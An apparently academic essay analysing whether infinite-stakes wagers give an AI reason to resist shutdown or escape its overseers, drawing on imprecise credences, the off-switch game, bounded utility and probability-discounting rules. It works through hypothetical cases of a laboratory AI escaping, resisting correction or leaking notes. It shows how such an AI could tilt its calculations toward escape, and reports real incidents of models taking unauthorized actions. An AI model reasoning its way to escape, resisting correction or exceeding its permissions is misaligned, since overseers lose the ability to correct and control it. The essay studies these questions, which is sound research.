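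Two hypotheses with equal priors may no longer deserve equal credence once someone asserts one of them. Hájek and Jackson mention a reply to Pascal's mugging that every mugger has a symmetrical rival who would give you a similar reward for refusing. Yudkowsky considers a related reply, that the mugger might kill the people instead of saving them. He answers that even if the two priors matched exactly, the mugger's words would not be exactly as likely under both hypotheses.

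Suppose the AI gives credences of one in a billion to r+ and to its counterpart a+. It then receives an anonymous message urging it to escape for the sake of endless future happiness. If such a message is more likely under r+ than under a+ by one part in a billion, the two credences now differ by about 10⁻¹⁸. If the gain is worth 10³⁰ units, this difference adds 10¹² units to the expected value of resisting, which is a hundred times the loss of everyone on Earth on the scale used earlier.

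The message might equally well count against escaping, since people who want to cause a disaster also send messages like this. Not escaping would then have the advantage, but the two sides still wouldn't balance. When the AI makes up a story itself, nobody is trying to persuade it, so there is a stronger case for giving that story and its opposite equal credence.

### Credences without exact values

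The AI needs a reason to call two credences equal, but it also needs a reason to call one of them larger, and in complex cases it may have neither. Many philosophers think it should then have an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For example, someone selling a house might think the chance of getting the asking price is at least 0.5 without being able to say whether it is 0.637.

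Formally, an agent with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions, which contains every function that the evidence doesn't rule out. Each function gives every hypothesis an exact probability, so the AI can calculate an expected value for each act under each function.

Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, uses such ranges of credence to argue against Pascal. A person's credence in God might range from zero to some higher number. On every probability function that gives God a positive probability, wagering for God has infinite expected value. On the function that gives God zero, only worldly benefits count, and these may favour not wagering. Since the functions give different results, reason doesn't require this person to wager. Hájek notes that Pascal wanted a conclusion that held for everyone with a positive credence. The same test can apply to the functions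 that represent one person's credence.

*Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* (Duncan, 2003) replies that the person in Hájek's example is dogmatic. Evidence can't raise a probability of zero, so the bottom of the range would stay at zero even if a voice boomed from the sky and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, appeared there. The same person would refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists. Rinard (2018) also finds that the wager fails if the range includes zero but succeeds if it doesn't.

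The AI can avoid Duncan's objection because only D, the difference between its credences, needs a range that includes zero. Suppose r+ ranges from 2.999999 to 3.000001 in a million, while r−, a+ and a− stay at 2, 2 and 1 in a million. D then ranges from −10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹², although every function gives all four hypotheses a positive probability. The AI can still learn, because if new evidence doubled r+ on every function, D would rise to about 3 in a million on all of them, which would favour resisting.

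Under Mogensen's rule for such cases, the maximality rule, you should prefer one act to another only if it has a higher expected value on every function in your set. You are indifferent if their expected values are equal on every function. Otherwise, you have no preference between them, but you aren't indifferent either.

Mogensen uses this rule to compare bednets with a charity that grants wishes to sick children. Granting a wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life with bednets at around $4,500, so the bednets look far better. But if bednets change the chance of human extinction by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, that change could outweigh everything else, and nobody knows whether bednets would raise or lower it. Mogensen argues that some reasonable probability functions favour the wishes,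 so someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets.

Having no preference is very different from being indifferent, and a small bonus shows why. If two acts are exactly equal, a bonus of one unit makes the act that carries it better. If they are incomparable, the bonus may change nothing. Mogensen doesn't give this test, but it follows from the maximality rule. Avoiding the ordinary cost of resisting can serve as the bonus for accepting. With stakes of 10³⁰ units and D between −10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹², resisting could be ahead or behind by up to 10¹⁸ units before this cost:

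| Ordinary cost of resisting | If D is exactly zero | If D runs from −10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | Neither is better |
| 1,000 units | Accept | Neither is better |
| 10¹⁰ units | Accept | Neither is better |
| 2 × 10¹⁸ units | Accept | Accept |

If the stakes are infinite, no finite harm can settle the choice. Imprecise credence therefore gives the overseers only partial protection. The AI no longer has to resist correction, but it doesn't have to accept it either, even if resisting would be as bad as the loss of everyone on Earth.

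Duncan's modest version of the many-gods objection has the same limit. Exact cancellation would let ordinary reasons decide, but refusing to say which god is more probable does not. *Should you go with your best guess?* makes the same distinction about the far future, suggesting that we may have no reason to think an action good, bad or "precisely neutral" in expectation.

### Choosing when neither act is better

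Greaves compares three rules for acting on imprecise credences. Here is what each means for an AI whose functions disagree about resisting:

- **Liberal:** an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value on every function. The AI may resist or accept.
- **Restrictive:** an act is impermissible if another act has a higher expected value on any function. Whatever the AI does is wrong.
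- **Supervaluational:** an act is definitely permissible only if it passes the liberal test, with no function dissenting in favour of a single better act. Here it is indeterminate whether the AI may resist, and also whether it may accept.

Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising of the three because it best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. The liberal rule makes the AI's position look like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay. Most people in the donkey's place would just pick a pile. The liberal rule also raises a practical worry for overseers, because they need an AI that accepts correction and this rule merely allows it to.

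One natural remedy is to let finite reasons decide whenever the infinite ones don't favour either act. People seem to do something similar. Greaves notes that choosing a job, having a child or giving up caffeine can also involve strong reasons on both sides with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people use their judgment and decide. The laboratory AI could do the same, and it would then accept the shutdown because of the 1,000 units of harm.

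The remedy works for a choice between two acts but can fail when there are three. Suppose the AI could also email its notes to every other laboratory before accepting the shutdown. Under all its probability functions, this would slightly raise the chance of infinite good, but the leak would do 2,000 units of harm. Suppose also that D's range is wide enough to make resisting incomparable with both other options. The AI then prefers accepting to resisting and resisting to leaking, both on finite grounds. But it prefers leaking to accepting because of the infinite good, so its preferences form a cycle.

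The AI could break the circle by first ruling out any option whose infinite prospects are worse than another's on every function, and then choosing the remaining option with the least finite harm. Accepting is ruled out because it is worse than leaking in this way, and resisting does less harm than leaking, so the AI resists. If it had been unable to leak its notes, it would have accepted. Mogensen observes that the maximality rule can also permit an act when there are only two options and forbid it when a third is added.

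The maximality rule can also permit every choice in a sequence that is worse overall than another available sequence. Mogensen cites an example from Adam Elga in which someone can take two bets, one after the other, that together guarantee a profit of $5. The rule allows this person to decline each bet and so miss the $5. Similarly, the AI in the laboratory might escape at noon and hand itself back at one o'clock, and each act could be permissible when it happens. But if returning leaves the infinite prospects as they would have been without the escape, the AI has done 1,000 units of harm and gained nothing.

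Duncan thinks incomparability is often the wrong verdict. Suppose one lottery ticket pays $3,000 and has a chance of winning somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and another pays $5,997 and has a chance between 1/3 and 1. The first is worth between $0 and $2,000, and the second between $1,999 and $5,997. These ranges overlap by only a dollar, but that is enough to make the choice indeterminate under Hájek's rule for comparing ranges, even though the second ticket is clearly the better bet.

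Duncan would apply the usual rules for choosing under uncertainty to the ranges. Under one of these rules, minimax regret, you choose the act whose greatest possible shortfall in expected value, compared with the alternative, is smallest. With stakes of 10³⁰ units, an ordinary cost of 10¹⁰, and D ranging from −10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹², the AI's greatest possible regret is 10¹⁸ + 10¹⁰ units from resisting and 10¹⁸ − 10¹⁰ from accepting, so it should accept. But if the top of the range is one part in a million higher, the greatest possible regret from accepting rises by 10¹² units, and the AI should resist. The two ends of the range now have to balance almost exactly, as the credences did before.

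*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that the maximality rule's verdict can also depend on an arbitrary decision about which extreme probability functions to include, because there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible ones. If D runs from just above zero to 10⁻¹², the AI must resist, but if one more function takes the bottom of the range just below zero, the AI may either resist or accept correction.

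Some Bayesians, who treat credences as exact probabilities and update them on evidence, would avoid these problems by rejecting imprecision. Greaves describes a sceptic who says that a rational agent settles on one credence function and maximizes expected value. That gives the AI a definite answer, but D will then almost certainly be slightly above or below zero, so the wager again favours one side.

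Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that a credence spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1 prevents inductive learning in some cases. This could be a problem for overseers, who might hope to avoid the edges of the range by making it very wide. An AI with credences that wide might never have to resist correction, but it also might not learn from evidence that its overseers were right to shut it down.

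## What could tip the balance for or against accepting correction

An AI that is free either to resist or to accept correction is little comfort to its overseers. They would like a reason that favours accepting by a wide margin, since a small error could reverse a margin of one in a trillion. An escape is hard to undo, a patient AI leaves time for learning, and an AI that wants to escape may have something wrong with it. Each of these differences might supply such a reason, but each has a counterpart that favours resisting. The laboratory AI has to compare each difference with its counterpart before it knows which way D, the overall credence advantage of resisting, should move.

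### Choices that nobody can undo

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, worries about AIs that can change the world irreversibly. An AI might use up a non-renewable resource, permanently alter people's preferences or cause human extinction. In a milder example, which Neth takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI stops climate change by a method that turns the sky orange for ever. Escaping also looks irreversible. If the laboratory AI mistakenly copies itself to servers that its overseers can't find, they can't undo the mistake, whereas they can switch it back on after a mistaken shutdown.

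If overseers delete an AI and its notes without keeping a copy, and nobody else ever has the same idea, the world loses the AI's discovery forever. Gentler forms of correction, such as pausing the AI and storing a copy, avoid this loss, so overseers can easily strengthen their case by choosing one of them.

An escape that nobody can reverse protects good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose overseers who could still reach the escaped AI would stop half of the endless futures it might create, whether happy or miserable. If the AI put itself beyond their reach, it would double both r+ and r−, so two credences that started equal would stay equal. Irreversibility favours accepting correction only if overseers would stop a larger share of the miserable futures than of the happy ones. That depends on how well they judge, which matters more than irreversibility itself.

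### What waiting costs

If the overseers keep a copy, accepting correction only delays the discovery, which loses relatively little when the benefits never end. Suppose the discovery would add one unit of value a day forever. With surreal utilities, starting ten years late lowers its value from ω to about ω − 3,650. At a credence of 3 in a million, the expected loss is about a hundredth of a unit, while escaping does 1,000 units of harm. Under the extended decision rule, the delay could only break a tie, because it leaves the probability of infinite good unchanged.

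Waiting is riskier if the opportunity might disappear. Suppose each year brings a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilization collapses or that everyone abandons the research. Waiting ten years then lowers r+ by about 1 per cent, or 3 in a hundred million, and even that small a loss of probability outweighs any finite harm. But people may also learn during those ten years. If r− is 2 in a million and they learn to avoid a tenth of the infinite losses, r− falls by 20 in a hundred million, which makes waiting the better choice. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and an AI that expects an early collapse, or expects people to learn very little, would reach the opposite conclusion.

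Neth sets out a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. It gives the AI a reason to keep studying the question, but no reason to let someone switch it off in the meantime. Under the theorem, an agent can't expect to do worse by learning something before it chooses if it maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its credences by the standard rule. Learning must also have no downside of its own, so it must leave the agent's options and values unchanged. A shutdown breaks this condition because it takes away the AI's options, and retraining may break it by changing the AI's values.

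Neth adds that agents with imprecise credences don't always value learning, even when they would give up nothing to learn, so an AI with such credences might prefer not to find out more.

The AI doesn't have to do the learning itself, because its overseers can study the fault and a repaired successor can check the research. That is enough for an AI that wants endless happy lives and doesn't mind who brings them about, but not for one that wants something its successor won't want, such as endless paperclips. An escaped AI can also go on learning, and it could hand itself back if it changed its mind. But it would still have the fault that led its overseers to intervene, and if that fault affects how it reads evidence, more evidence may only make it more confident.

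### Stabilizing assumptions

Bostrom considers whether the extended decision rule could lead to sensible decisions under a stabilizing assumption, a belief about the world that brings infinite considerations into line with ordinary ones. In a theological version, an infinite reward is most likely to come from a god who approves of decent conduct, so decent conduct is also the best bet for infinite good. In a naturalistic version, infinite good is most likely to come from a future civilization with better physics, so the best bet is to help civilization survive and keep learning.

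Bostrom writes about human conduct, but an AI could adopt either assumption. In the laboratory case, the theological assumption favours accepting the shutdown, because breaking out would betray people's trust and leave a fault unrepaired. But it supports oversight only as far as ordinary morality does. If the overseers wanted to retrain the AI to help them seize power, a god who approves of decent conduct might well prefer it to refuse. The assumption also has familiar alternatives, such as that a god rewards rebels.

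The naturalistic assumption is more useful, because it concerns things that people can investigate. A faulty AI that nobody can control endangers civilization, so an AI that wants civilization to last has a reason to stay correctable. However, an AI that expects its overseers to start a nuclear war could use the same assumption to argue that it should take over. Which argument is stronger depends on whether civilization is more likely to last with human oversight of AI or without it. That question is hard, but it doesn't turn on tiny differences in credence in baby universes, and an AI could have good evidence on it.

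The extended decision rule makes research into infinite prospects so valuable that an AI might also see a reason to protect its own work. But research goes better when other people can find and correct a researcher's errors, and the laboratory AI has a known error. Shutting it down may slow the work, but a delay does little harm unless the opportunity disappears. The case for continuing would be stronger if the AI were sound and the only system able to do the work, but it cannot establish that by itself.

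### The off-switch game

All these comparisons depend on whether the overseers can tell good plans from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simple model to show why this matters. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a human, but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan with an unknown utility U for the human, and three options:

- carry out the plan without giving the human a chance to stop it, which yields U
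- propose the plan and wait, which yields U if the human allows it and 0 if the human switches the robot off
- switch itself off, which yields 0

A rational human allows the plan if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative, so the robot can infer that a plan the human stops is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that proposing the plan is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

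Neth works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance that she says no, which is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. Even if the range is from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure she will like the hotel, asking is still worth slightly more than booking without asking, at 40.5 compared with 40.

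The result depends on the connection between Alice's answer and the value of the hotel. If lightning might switch Rob off, Rob learns nothing about the hotel from it and gains nothing by staying exposed. The many-gods objection leaves out this connection when it compares resisting and accepting as if they were two lottery tickets. An AI that accepts correction benefits from its overseers' judgement to the extent that their judgement is good.

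### The game with infinite stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use ordinary finite utilities, so applying the game to infinite ones goes beyond their results. Suppose the AI's plan would bring infinite gain with credence g and infinite loss with credence b. The AI can proceed without asking or defer to its overseers. They judge wrongly with probability e, which means that they stop a plan that would have brought infinite gain or allow one that brings infinite loss. Assume for now that nothing infinite follows if they stop it. Under the extended decision rule, the scores are:

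- **Proceed:** g − b
- **Defer:** (1 − e)g − eb

By deferring, the AI gives up a share e of the possible gains and avoids a share 1 − e of the possible losses. Deferring therefore wins when

(1 − e)b > eg

Let g and b both be one in a million, which is as even a balance as a critic of the wager could ask for. Proceeding scores zero. If the overseers are wrong one time in ten, deferring scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in a million. Equal infinite stakes don't produce a tie here, because the overseers stop most of the losses and let most of the gains through. Other error rates give these results:

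| Overseers' error rate (e) | Score for deferring, in millionths, if g = b = 1 | Proceeding beats deferring if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Never, if b is positive |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | g is more than 99 times b |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | g is more than 9 times b |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | g is more than 2.3 times b |
| 0.5 | 0 | g is more than b |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | g is more than a ninth of b |

With an error rate of one in ten, the reason to defer is also robust. In the earlier case, changing r+ by one part in a million was enough to reverse the AI's decision. To reverse it here, g would have to become nine times as large as b. The sizes of the gain and loss also matter much less. If the rule takes them into account and the gain is twice as large as the loss, deferring is still better as long as g is less than 4.5 times b.

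The laboratory overseers, though, are acting on a fault they found, not on a judgment of the AI's infinite prospects, and may never have thought about baby universes. Their decision can still be informative if faults are more common in AIs whose escape would end in disaster. Suppose overseers like these would shut down 90 per cent of the AIs that would cause infinite loss by escaping, and 60 per cent of those that would cause infinite gain. They would then allow 40 per cent of the gains and 10 per cent of the losses, so with g and b at one in a million, deferring scores 0.3 in a million. When g equals b, deferring scores higher than proceeding whenever the two error rates, here 0.6 and 0.1, add up to less than 1. Overseers who shut down every AI, or who toss a coin, have error rates that add up to 1, so deferring to them only ties with proceeding.

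The answer is the same for the laboratory AI, which already knows what its overseers have decided. When it learns that they want to shut it down, it should multiply g by 0.6 and b by 0.9, then rescale all its credences to add up to 1. An infinite loss from escaping is then one and a half times as likely as an infinite gain, so the AI should accept the shutdown.

Stopping the plan may also lead to an infinitely good or bad outcome. For example, the overseers might retrain the AI badly, as in hypothesis a−. Suppose they stop the AI nine times in ten, and the probability that stopping it leads to an infinitely bad outcome exceeds the probability of an infinitely good one by one in a million. This lowers the score for deferring by 0.9 in a million, so a score of 0.8 in a million becomes −0.1 and the AI should proceed. If careful overseers would probably build a better successor, the same term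 favours deferring. The AI therefore has to judge both how well its overseers choose which plans to stop and how well they handle corrections.

### Overseers who get it wrong

The game gives the AI no reason to defer to overseers who are worse than chance. Malicious overseers might stop the AI because its plan would help everyone, or allow a plan because it would hurt their enemies. At an error rate of 0.9, deferring scores −0.8 in a million, while proceeding and switching itself off both score zero. People might welcome an AI that won't obey such overseers, but an AI that wrongly believes its overseers are malicious does the same calculation and gets the same result.

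Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even well-meaning people may be poor judges. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler couldn't recognise a driving fault. An AI that understands physics far better than its overseers might see them in much the same way.

Their more general result assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is then

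σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, E[π′] is the expected value of that rate, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human responds to the plan's value, and less when it is confident and the human often overrules it. A robot that is certain what the human wants waits only if the human is perfectly rational.

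The model assumes that people are more careful when more is at stake, so their chance of making a mistake falls towards zero as the stakes grow. This assumption breaks down when the stakes are infinite, because it implies that the overseers are infallible. Infallibility would favor deferring to them, but people are careful only about stakes they can see, and the overseers can't tell from an escape whether it will lead to endless happiness or endless misery.

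*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve assumption, allows for any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. This makes the incentive to defer easier to work out, but doesn't ensure that it is positive.

In the second hotel case, where Rob is 90 per cent sure of Alice's preference, Neth shows that a small chance of error removes Rob's incentive to ask her. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking outright is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking once ε passes about 1.2 per cent. Alice might easily be that unreliable, since people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves. Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer if it may then ignore her, and at an error rate of 2 per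 cent it would book the hotel whatever she said.

The laboratory AI could likewise listen to its overseers and then escape anyway. Given the overseers' error rates of 0.6 and 0.1, it would escape whenever it considered g more than 1.5 times as large as b. Almost any enthusiasm for its own research could lead it to consider g that large.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI has new incentives to disable its off switch. If the laboratory AI has seen results that its overseers haven't, it may think they decided out of ignorance. It could show them the results, if they have time to check them this evening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn about U only from the human. If it had another source of information, it might disable the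 switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Designers could try to make the AI certain that its overseers are right, which sets e to zero. In the infinite game, the AI would then defer whenever b was positive. Neth doubts this would work, because an AI that can't imagine people sending misleading signals would be bad at many useful tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Neth also cites work by Milli and by Carey on how an AI with a mistaken model of people can fail to defer.

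The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values exactly. Neth argues that if overseers make mistakes, designers have to give the AI the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. With infinite stakes, they would need to get the ratio of g to b roughly right, although nobody has observed either kind of outcome. That is still easier than exact cancellation because it allows a margin of error, which widens as overseers get better.

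### Distrusting an argument for resisting

If an AI is persuaded to escape, that is evidence about its own values as well as about the world. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent credence that its values are faulty. If half of all faulty AIs would reach an argument for escaping, but only 5 per cent of sound ones would, reaching such an argument should raise that credence to about 53 per cent.

This can change which option is better. Suppose that a+ and a− are equal and that, if the AI is sound, escaping brings infinite gain with credence 3 in a million and infinite loss with credence 1 in a million. If it is faulty, the two credences are swapped. Before the AI notices that its reasoning favours escaping, D is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 in a million, which favours escaping. Afterwards, D is about −0.1 in a million, so the AI should accept correction, because reaching the conclusion that it should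 escape is itself evidence that it is faulty.

But the calculation assumes that sound AIs rarely reach such arguments, and an AI can reach the infinite wager without bad values, using four premises and some multiplication. If half of all sound AIs would reach it too, reaching it is no evidence of a fault, and the AI's credence in a fault stays at 10 per cent. How the AI reached the argument is better evidence. An AI that thought of r+ and never looked for r− has probably been looking for an excuse, whereas one that wrote down all four hypotheses and found a small positive D may only have been thorough.

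A fault in training could also push an AI the other way, making it too willing to obey. An argument for accepting correction would then deserve the same suspicion. To know how to adjust, an AI needs evidence about which way systems like it tend to err.

Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In July 2026, it reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It was evaluating them without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a third party had misconfigured the test environment, giving them internet access. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security, the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of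 a narrow task, and their "motivated reasoning".

People have disagreed about how much to read into these incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic first told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. None of the incidents involved an infinite wager. But if motivated reasoning is a real tendency in such systems, their errors systematically lean towards conclusions that let them carry on with their tasks, such as "I should escape and finish my research". An AI with this tendency should discount its arguments for resisting correction more heavily than its arguments for accepting it.

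The balance depends partly on how likely the AI is to have a fault in the first place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive as very unlikely in the models it covers. Among other limitations, it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected. The evaluation group METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk of catastrophic harm is probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

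METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, but their verdict still makes it hard for an AI to argue that its developers have checked its values and found them sound. The AI also cannot safely rely on inspecting its own values, since a fault in them might affect the inspection. A starting credence of 10 per cent may be too high or too low, but one close to zero would be hard to defend.

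Self-distrust could lead an honest AI to submit to bad overseers. Even if it correctly concludes that they mean to misuse it, it may dismiss that conclusion as a symptom of its own malfunction. Overseers have motives of their own, and could describe every objection as a malfunction. The AI has to weigh its evidence about itself together with its evidence about them. In the laboratory, the overseers have found an actual fault, so both kinds of evidence favour accepting correction.

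### Obedience at any price

Suppose the overseers find the reason they hoped for, and it favors deferring by 0.3 in a million. The reasoning is still fanatical, though it now supports the overseers. With infinite stakes, that advantage outweighs every finite downside of accepting correction, just as the original wager outweighed every finite downside of resisting it.

Suppose the laboratory AI also runs a city's flood barrier. A storm is coming, and its overseers, who have forgotten about the barrier, order it to shut down at once. It can warn them, since a warning doesn't prevent the correction. If they don't listen, it has to let the city flood. The order gives it a little evidence that these overseers make mistakes, but this matters only if it moves their error rates past the threshold. The people in the city don't affect the comparison. Making the stakes finite hardly helps. If each infinite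 stake is replaced by 10³⁰ units, deferring is ahead by 3 × 10²³ units, and the AI would obey an order even if doing so killed everyone on Earth.

An AI with an infinite reason to accept correction also has an infinite reason to make sure it can be corrected. It would accept any finite loss to raise the chance that its off switch works from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. It might imprison technicians who could cut the wrong cable, or sabotage other laboratories whose systems might interfere with the switch. Soares and colleagues asked corrigible AIs to repair broken safety measures, but they presumably did not intend such extreme actions.

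The AI might also stop doing anything useful. Every act, even opening a window, has some chance of causing an infinite loss, so the AI has a reason to ask permission first, and the time people spend answering is only a finite loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a milder form of this problem in their game. Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer, but past a certain point it lowers the value the robot produces. That value falls further when the robot has more actions to choose from.

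The AI's obedience would also be unreliable. When g equals b, it defers whatever else is at stake if the overseers' two error rates add up to 0.99, and resists whatever else is at stake if they add up to 1.01. Someone could turn it against its overseers just by persuading it that they were slightly worse judges than it had thought. Overseers who want an AI to accept correction whatever it believes about them would have to build acceptance in as a constraint, rather than let it depend on this sum.

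## Decision rules that keep a small remainder from deciding

Designers who don't want an AI's obedience to depend on a remainder of one in a trillion have two options. They can change how the AI weighs huge stakes, so that a small remainder no longer outweighs ordinary harm, or they can exclude the decision to accept correction from that weighing. Most work on weighing huge stakes concerns people's gambles, so the laboratory examples extend it to AI.

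### Capping utility

An AI with bounded utility assigns no outcome a value above some number B or below −B. Suppose small amounts count in full, but each further unit adds less as the total nears the cap, so that endless happiness is worth B. If B is 10¹², a credence advantage of 10⁻¹² for resisting is worth one unit, and the 1,000 units of harm outweigh it. The advantage would have to exceed one in a billion to outweigh that harm, and about 1 per cent to outweigh the loss of everyone on Earth. Finite harm therefore counts again, although a larger advantage can still decide, since one in a million is worth a million units.

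The cap has to be in the right range. A cap of 10³⁰, the figure used earlier, is too high to stop the one-in-a-trillion advantage from determining the choice. But if the cap is as low as 10¹⁰, the AI would treat the loss of a thousand Earths as hardly worse than the loss of ten.

Beckstead and Thomas distinguish a bound on value from a bound on utility. If value is bounded, extra happy lives eventually stop making the world much better, which anyone who adds up value across the world must reject. If only utility is bounded, extra lives keep making the world better, but the agent will take less and less risk to add them. An AI built to maximize total welfare could therefore have a cap on its utility, but it would be extremely cautious. Suppose a coin toss brings you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another toss brings 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second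 of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the cap, you should choose the first toss, just to avoid a chance of one more second of misery.

A cap also makes the AI's choice depend on places it can't affect. Suppose distant galaxies already hold so much happiness that the AI's utility is 0.99B. An infinite gain then adds only 0.01B, while an infinite loss takes away 1.99B. With the AI's original credences, resisting adds one chance in a million of each, so it should accept correction. If the galaxies are instead so full of suffering that its utility is −0.99B, the gain adds 1.99B and the loss takes away only 0.01B, so it should resist. Beckstead and Thomas count this kind of dependence as a serious drawback. It is also a problem for overseers, who can hardly check how much happiness or suffering other galaxies hold.

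A cap does not always prevent fanaticism, either. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that most real decisions involve small differences between intermediate probabilities. A voter's candidate may already have an even chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Likewise, the laboratory AI might be 99.99 per cent sure of an endlessly good future whatever it does, and think that escaping raises this chance by one in a trillion. In the endlessly good futures, its utility is at the cap even after 1,000 units of harm. The harm counts only in the remaining one case in 10,000, so the expected loss is 0.1 units. With the cap B at 10¹², the extra chance is still worth one unit, so the AI should resist.

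A very capable AI might not have a cap. Jake, a philosophy student who wrote about fanaticism in AI during a Stanford research fellowship, argues that superintelligences will be instrumentally rational, and that instrumentally rational agents are fanatical. A commenter replied that they might have bounded utility functions instead, and Jake answered that bounds tend to look arbitrary. Arbitrariness is a fair objection to a theory of what matters, but a weaker one to a design, since engineers often set somewhat arbitrary limits.

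### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, an idea that the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended. The obvious way to apply it is to set a threshold and ignore every hypothesis below it. The laboratory AI's credences, in millionths, are r+ = 3.000001, r− = 2, a+ = 2 and a− = 1, and its decision depends on where the threshold falls among them:

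| Threshold (millionths) | Hypotheses left | D (millionths) | With infinite stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0 | Accept, on finite grounds |
| 2.5 | r+ | 3.000001 | Resist |
| 1.5 | r+, r−, a+ | −0.999999 | Accept |
| 0.5 | All four | 0.000001 | Resist |

A threshold of 2.5 is worse for the overseers than no threshold, because it removes both of the hypotheses that favour accepting correction.

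The result also depends on how finely the AI divides its hypotheses. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the AI splits r+ into ten versions, one for each server it might escape to. Each version has a credence of about 0.3, so the rule ignores all ten, and the AI should accept correction. If it instead splits the two hypotheses that favour accepting and leaves r+ whole, it should resist. An AI that wanted to escape could choose the second division.

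Beckstead and Thomas find the same fault in everyday cases. Suppose you are offered an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If you count the ways separately, you ignore them all and value the offer at nothing.

Bostrom doubts that any probability threshold can be set in the right place. The threshold has to be low enough for people to worry about nuclear accidents, but we reasonably think an infinite universe is more probable than a meltdown at any particular reactor. A threshold low enough to include the meltdown therefore also includes the possibility of infinite value. It may still exclude hypotheses about what one AI's escape would lead to, which are much less probable than an infinite universe.

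Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. The AI orders an act's possible results from worst to best, then gives the extreme ends only enough weight to break ties. If each end covers a probability of one in 100,000, all the laboratory AI's infinite gains and losses fall within the ends. The 1,000 units of harm therefore determine its choice, and it accepts correction. Splitting r+ among ten servers doesn't change that choice, because all ten versions are still among the best results.

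This version has a strange consequence near the threshold. Suppose one option has a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives, and another has a probability a trillionth of a per cent higher, just above the threshold, of creating a single happy life. The first option then counts as no better than the second. Tarsney points out that tail discounting also doesn't discount middling probabilities. If the AI thinks an endlessly good future has an even chance of happening even if it doesn't resist, that future isn't in the tail, and an extra chance of one in a trillion is again enough to make the AI resist.

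### Ignoring small differences

To cover the even-chance case, a rule has to ignore small differences between acts as well as small probabilities. Tarsney describes one such rule, called quantile discounting. The AI ranks each act's possible results from worst to best, then compares the two acts at each rank, such as median against median. If resisting correction does better over only a tiny range of ranks and accepting it does better over a large one, the AI accepts it.

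In the laboratory, resisting correction does better over about a millionth of the ranks, where it brings infinite gain and accepting doesn't. Accepting is 1,000 units better over almost all the rest. If the AI ignores any range covering less than one in 100,000 of the ranks, it should accept correction, and a slight change in r+ doesn't alter that result.

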